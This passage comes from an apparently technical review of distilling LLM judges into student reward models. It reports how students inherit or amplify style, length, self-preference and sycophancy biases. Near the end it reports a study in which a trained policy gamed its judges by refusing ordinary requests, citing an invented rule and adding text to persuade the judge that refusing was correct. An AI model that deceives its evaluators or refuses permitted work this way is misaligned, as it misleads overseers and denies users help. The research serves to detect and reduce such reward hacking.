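The student can also learn a shortcut that the judge doesn't use. Suppose the judge is unbiased, but in 90% of training pairs the better answer has bullet points and the worse one doesn't, perhaps because the strongest model that wrote the answers uses them often. A student that only looks for bullet points agrees with the judge on 90% of these pairs and of held-out pairs from the same source. In reinforcement learning, all the rollouts in a group come from one policy, and bullet points may be unrelated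 to which rollout is better. The student's agreement with the judge could then be close to 50%. Better labels can't fix this, because the labels were already right. The training data needs pairs in which only the worse answer has bullet points.

### A student with more style bias than its teacher

*RM-Distiller* has the clearest example of such a shortcut. Four models wrote answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored two answers per prompt without explaining its scores. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to predict which answer GPT-4o preferred. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, style favours the worse answer, so the gap between a model's accuracy on easy pairs and on hard ones again indicates how much it depends on style.

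| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 83.8% | 48.2% | 35.6 |
| The student model before training | 69.6% | 34.3% | 35.3 |
| Student trained on GPT-4o's labels alone | 91.9% | 13.6% | 78.3 |
| The same, with score margins | 90.9% | 19.0% | 71.9 |
| The same, with minimally edited pairs as well | 79.8% | 34.6% | 45.2 |
| Full method, with a language-modelling term as well | 86.4% | 32.2% | 54.2 |

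Training on the labels alone more than doubled the gap. On hard pairs, the student chose the wrong answer 86% of the time, much more often than either GPT-4o or the untrained student. GPT-4o's own bias toward style can't fully explain this. *RM-Distiller* attributes it to the training pairs, because answers sampled from different models tend to differ in length and formatting as well as in quality.

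The full method makes three changes:

- **Score margins.** The student learns how far apart GPT-4o's two scores were, instead of only which was higher. The loss is the squared difference between the student's lead and the teacher's lead.
- **Minimally edited pairs.** The teacher works out why the rejected answer is worse and corrects it with as few changes as possible. If an answer recommends `L[0]` for the last element of a Python list, the teacher changes it to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The two versions have the same length and format, so style can't explain why one is better.
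- **A language-modelling term.** The student keeps practising next-word prediction on answers that the teacher wrote, so that it doesn't lose its general grasp of language.

The edited pairs accounted for most of the reduction in the style gap, cutting it by 27 points. The language-modelling term raised average accuracy but widened the gap again. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, every step narrowed the gap, from 70.0 points to 64.3, 58.5 and 52.6, so the language-modelling term's effect on the gap is unclear.

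Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the choice of pairs matters even more than these changes. It replaced the sampled pairs with ones from a curated preference collection, keeping only those where the teacher agreed with the collection's labels. With these pairs, a student trained on labels alone scored 43.2% on hard pairs and 81.7% on easy ones, a gap of 38.5 points, which is close to GPT-4o's. The full method did no better on hard pairs with the same collection, scoring 42.0%.

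Results were similar on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handwritten pairs with a tempting wrong answer, where no student matched its teacher. The teachers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, scored 70.0% and 75.0%, and the untrained student scored 44.4%. Training on GPT-4o's labels alone lowered the student's score to 30.0%, while the full method raised it to 57.5%. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the student scored 47.5% with labels alone and 63.8% with the full method.

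Length was the hardest part. GPT-4o judged 44.1% of the length pairs correctly, the untrained student 20.6%, the full-method student 17.7% and the label-only student 5.9%. These percentages imply only 17 pairs, so the full-method student got three right and the label-only student got one.

The paper also trained policies with both of GPT-4o's students, using three algorithms and two sets of prompts. The starting policy's answers averaged 1,017 in length on AlpacaEval 2.0. After training, the average over the six runs was 2,251 with the label-only student and 2,246 with the full-method student. The full method produced better policies, with length-adjusted win rates 1.9 to 2.7 points higher. But their answers grew about as much, even though the full-method student had done better on the benchmarks for style and length bias. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since the starting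 policy wrote short answers. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the benchmark's judge, which makes the quality gain harder to interpret.

### Counterexamples in the training pairs

A developer who knows which biases to expect can add pairs that contradict them. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 biases, including length, formatting, confident wording and citations. GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that each prominently displayed one of these features. It then checked whether the original good answer was still better and discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed this check.

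The test rewrites pairs so that only the worse answer has the biasing feature, then counts how many correct verdicts this reverses. Position bias and two biases that come from the wording around the answers don't apply to scalar models, which leaves nine biases. The table has the results for a scalar model built from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data and loss | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on rewritten pairs | Correct verdicts reversed |
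|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, pairwise loss | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary pairs, contrastive loss | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| With counterexamples, pairwise loss | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| With counterexamples, contrastive loss | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

The contrastive loss, which compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once, helped a little. But the counterexamples more than halved the reversals with either loss, and they barely changed accuracy on the original pairs.

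The models trained with counterexamples may have overcorrected, however. An unbiased model should be about as accurate on the rewritten pairs as on the originals, but these models were up to five points more accurate on the rewritten pairs. The rewriting may simply have made the worse answers worse. But in the counterexamples, as in Yin and colleagues' tests, the feature always belongs to a wrong answer, so the model may have learned to mark it down everywhere. Adding good answers with the feature as well would be safer, because the feature would then no longer predict that an answer is wrong.

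### Biases in the teacher's own labels

Counterexamples work only if the teacher labels them correctly. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a bias that is easy to miss, a teacher's preference for its own writing. They trained Mistral-7B as a generative judge to reproduce a larger model's verdicts and explanations for about 3,400 pairs of answers. To test for the bias, they used pairs from the OffsetBias collection in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a flawed answer and another model had written the better one.

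| Source of the verdicts and explanations | Accuracy on OffsetBias pairs | Accuracy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral-7B) | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected with help from GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 71.5% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the student better at ordinary judging but much more likely to prefer GPT-4's flawed answers. Those answers were meant to look attractive, so part of this may be a general preference for polished text. But GPT-3.5's student did better on the same pairs, which suggests that something specific to GPT-4 also contributed.

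Students also learn some of the bias from the explanations. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained students only on pairs where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, GPT-4's student scored 18.0% on the OffsetBias pairs and GPT-3.5's scored 23.0%. The labels were identical, so the explanations must account for the remaining difference. In one explanation, GPT-4 praised the depth and detail typical of its own answers.

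The AGDe-Judge method uses a second model as an assistant. It first trains a small model on the verdicts where the teacher and the assistant agree, and uses that model to find and drop pairs with doubtful labels. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to account for them. On the OffsetBias pairs, dropping pairs alone gave 27.4%, rewriting explanations alone gave 33.5%, and doing both gave 39.1%.

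This is still below the 50% expected by chance, and a student trained on Qwen2.5-7B's uncorrected verdicts scored 36.0%. Changing the teacher was therefore almost as effective as correcting it, though GPT-4's student scored higher on RewardBench than Qwen's (96.2% against 91.5%). A scalar student doesn't learn from explanations, so it would inherit only the bias in the labels. Liu, Li and colleagues didn't train any policies with these judges.

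To correct labels, a developer first has to know how large the bias is, and the judge's verdicts can't reveal that. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for a standard model of pairwise judging. Suppose answer a comes first and answer b second. If θ is an answer's true quality, x is 1 if it has bullet points and 0 if not, c is the judge's bonus for bullet points and κ is its bonus for the first position, then, with σ as in the earlier formulas,

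$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\bigl(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\bigr)$$

Adding some amount δ to the quality of every answer with bullet points and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. A judge that gives a mediocre answer two extra points for bullet points therefore produces the same verdicts as a fair judge looking at a better answer. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two judges, and a student trained on the verdicts learns only the sum θ + cx. Judging pairs in both orders does, however, reveal the position bias κ.

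In experiments by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, the verdicts contained no evidence about c in any of 48 sets of comparisons, even when one set was 26 times as large as another. The solution was to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same θ, so any consistent preference between them must come from the bias.

Trusted labels, such as human verdicts, also help. On one part of LLMBar, using human labels to correct GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised their agreement with humans from 58% to 86%. Without such labels, a correction can do harm. On a set of news summaries, human raters preferred longer ones, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries the method found from 52% to 43%. A developer who subtracts a fixed length penalty from the student's scores runs the same risk.

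The two-version test takes little enough compute to run on both teacher and student before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose a developer takes 200 of the policy's answers, makes a copy of each that differs only in having bullet points, and has both models score all 400. If the score differences between versions have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average bonus for bullet points has a standard error of about 0.08 points. If both models give a bonus, that suggests the labels need correcting. If only the student does, it probably learned a shortcut, and its training pairs need to change.

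### What happens when a policy trains against the student

These tests use existing answers, but a policy in training produces new ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against many students of the same teacher and had the teacher grade the results. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Its instructions included a rule to mark down any answer designed to trick a judge.

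The students were Qwen3 models of two kinds. The label-only students, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade directly. The reasoning students, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and grade. They then practised with GRPO, using the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the teacher's grade and ŝ is the student's. The practice mainly fixed formatting. Beforehand, 5% to 10% of the students' verdicts were unreadable, and afterwards less than 1% were.

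Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on the students' rewards for up to 1,200 steps. For each student, the table shows its agreement with the teacher on 738 existing answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) alongside the teacher's grades for the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's grades for the policies |
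|---|---|---|
| 14B, label-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, label-only, with rubrics written by the teacher | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

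All the label-only students produced over-optimised policies, whose scores from the student kept rising after their answers had started to get worse by the teacher's standard. Most of these policies eventually earned the student's maximum score of 9. With larger students, answer quality peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter student. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried penalising drift from the original policy at four different strengths, and none prevented the decline.

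How often a student agreed with the teacher on existing answers predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14B label-only student agreed with the teacher more often than the 4B reasoning student did, and with rubrics it agreed more often than both reasoning students. A developer who chose between them by agreement on a held-out test set could easily have picked the wrong one.

The students that learned to reason by GRPO alone also wrote out their reasoning, but they had never seen the teacher's. The 4B version agreed with the teacher almost as often as its counterpart that had seen the teacher's reasoning, yet the policies trained against it were over-optimised. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the teacher's reasoning is essential, perhaps because the student learns from it how to grade as well as which grades to give. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction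 on their bias test. Judges that began by imitating GPT-4o's reasoning reversed 10.8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 14.3% for judges that began with labels alone.

The teacher's rising grades were misleading, however. In runs with the reasoning students, the grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the policies and found that it had learned to deceive judges by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule, and adding text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. The teacher gave these answers high grades. Rewriting the teacher's instructions several times, including adding rules against this trick, didn't help.

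The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, it preferred this small Llama policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. On the harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning student used similar means to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The policies built from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level. Newer judges may be harder to fool than GPT-4.1.

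Both kinds of student led to bad policies, but for different reasons. The label-only students rewarded answers that the teacher would have scored low, so they had not fully reproduced its scoring. The reasoning students reproduced it closely enough that the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the teacher itself. Training directly against the teacher might have led to the same exploit, though no run tested this.

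A developer can detect the first failure by sending a random sample of rollouts to the teacher and checking whether the gap between the student's scores and the teacher's is growing. If it is, the developer can stop the run or buy new labels. This check misses the second failure, because the teacher and student agree. That failure was obvious to people who read the answers, so it makes sense to have someone read a few dozen at regular intervals.

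### What the reasoning student costs

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter students on shorter reasoning that the teacher produced at lower effort settings. They kept only the cases where the shorter reasoning led to the same grade. The last column below uses the number of tokens to estimate the cost of scoring the worked example's 4.1 million rollouts, at the same small open-model prices. Scoring without reasoning would cost $280.

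| Teacher's effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the teacher | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | $310 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | $440 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | $1,080 |

Policies trained with the low-effort student were the most over-optimised. The medium-effort student produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5-7B, but on average the teacher graded both sets below the policies trained with the high-effort student. Since the teacher rewarded deception at high effort, it isn't clear that the high-effort policies were better for a user.

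The reasoning students used a lot of compute. Each policy run took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs. Half of the GPUs served the judge, which adds up to 3,840 GPU-hours of judging per run. Training a reasoning student took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, mostly for the GRPO stage, compared with 80 to 160 for a label-only student.

The 8B student may not even have saved much arithmetic compared with its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, which activates fewer parameters per token. If their reasoning is about equally long, the student does more arithmetic per verdict. The student does need far less memory, and it would save compute if the teacher were larger. But a developer whose judge is already an efficient mixture of experts should check whether a reasoning student saves compute before training one. A scalar student always saves compute, but it has to learn from labels alone.

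### Biases that remain in published reward models

Developers of scalar reward models have known about length bias for years, and many have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five released models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking. The results show which biases survive careful training, but not where each bias came from, because the models weren't trained to imitate a single known teacher.

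Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school mathematics problems by comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated their data to discourage length, so this looks like the overcorrection that counterexamples can cause.

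Other biases were still present in all five models:

- **Confidence.** When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers stated with doubt.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a model could otherwise judge correctly, it preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time.
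- **Familiar style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4.

The study also found that scalar models can have a position bias within a list of options, although they can't favour the first of two separate answers. When the correct choice moved between A, B, C and D, the models' results differed by 2 to 28 percentage points. This would matter for a policy that answers multiple-choice questions or summarises several options, and much less for one that writes essays.

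Fein and colleagues could remove some biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal activations h for long answers and for short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the "length direction" p, scaled to length one, and removed that part of the activations:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The method adds almost no computation per rollout. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between length and reward in the oldest model from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also reduced bias related to expressions of doubt and, in some of the models, to list position. It failed for bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

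In a further test, each model chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing among 64 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than a million rollouts do. A policy could still find other features correlated with length that the model continues to reward.

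### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trains one student on raw labels and another on debiased labels for the same pairs, then measures the bias in the policies each student produces. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary and bias-aware training pairs but evaluated the results only on benchmarks. *RM-Distiller* and Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies, but neither compared raw labels with debiased ones. So the best evidence that debiased labels lead to a less biased policy is indirect.

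The experiment would be affordable at the scale of the worked example. Labelling 100,000 pairs with one call each, in random order and without reasoning, would cost about $310 at GPT-5 prices. Labelling the same pairs with three reasoning judges in both orders would cost $7,900. Each policy run with a scalar student needs about 300 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, so three runs for each of the two students would cost about $3,600 in total at $2 per GPU-hour, although real runs take longer. Comparing the policies' answers would then show whether the extra $7,600 of judging changed their use of bullet points, their length or how good human readers find them.
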